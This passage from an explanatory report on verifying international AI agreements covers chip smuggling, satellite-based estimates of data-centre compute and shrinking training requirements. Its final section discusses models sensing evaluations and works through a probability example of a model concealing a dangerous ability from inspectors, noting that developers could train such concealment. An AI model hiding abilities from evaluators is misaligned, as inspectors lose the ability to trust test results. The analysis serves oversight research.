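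Chips outside known data centers are harder to account for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for tracking smuggled chips, including those that pass through repair shops, because a state could gather them in a secret cluster. It also warns that a state could probably defeat the security of current AI chips.

All these plans check whether countries follow rules about computing, data or models, but Baker and colleagues stress that somebody still has to work out whether the rules make anyone safer. Two countries could both comply with a limit on training while one gained a large advantage from a better algorithm. Daley points out that a model can also become more capable without another large training run if its developer gives it more computing power to reason about each problem.

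### What outsiders can observe today

Outside analysts can already estimate the size of large AI data centers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) concluded from satellite images and public documents that one of China's largest, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *Huawei Horinger*, a directory entry from the same research group, Epoch AI, estimates that the center has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment. The estimate is based on images, a model of the cooling equipment, company statements, and information on chip supply and efficiency.

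This is good evidence that a country couldn't easily hide a project of that size, but it is weaker evidence about smaller projects. At the same power per unit of computing, a cluster equivalent to 5,000 H100s would use about 10 megawatts and would be much harder to distinguish from other industrial buildings. The images also don't show what the chips are doing. Cottier and Bye think the Inner Mongolia site probably serves many kinds of users, and its servers suit both training and running large models.

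Small clusters will become more important as models need less computing power. Drexler notes that better algorithms have already greatly reduced the amount needed to train and run them. If the amount needed to train a model of a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for months.

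The largest sites would still matter, because their owners could use the same improvements to build something better. Monitoring them may therefore help show which country is likely to be ahead, which is what matters most if the fear is that one country will dominate another. Monitoring is much less useful if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to design a biological weapon, because more and more countries and companies will be able to reach that level with equipment nobody is watching.

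Inspectors could try to measure a model's abilities directly, but models sometimes produce text expressing suspicion that they are being tested. This makes good results harder to interpret, although it doesn't establish that models behave differently when they suspect a test, or that they would hide an ability.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a test would normally reveal that ability 90% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 4%. If a model with the ability would recognize the test and conceal the ability half the time, the chance falls only to 19%. Inspectors would also have to estimate how likely concealment was, and a developer that wanted to pass could train its model to conceal the ability.
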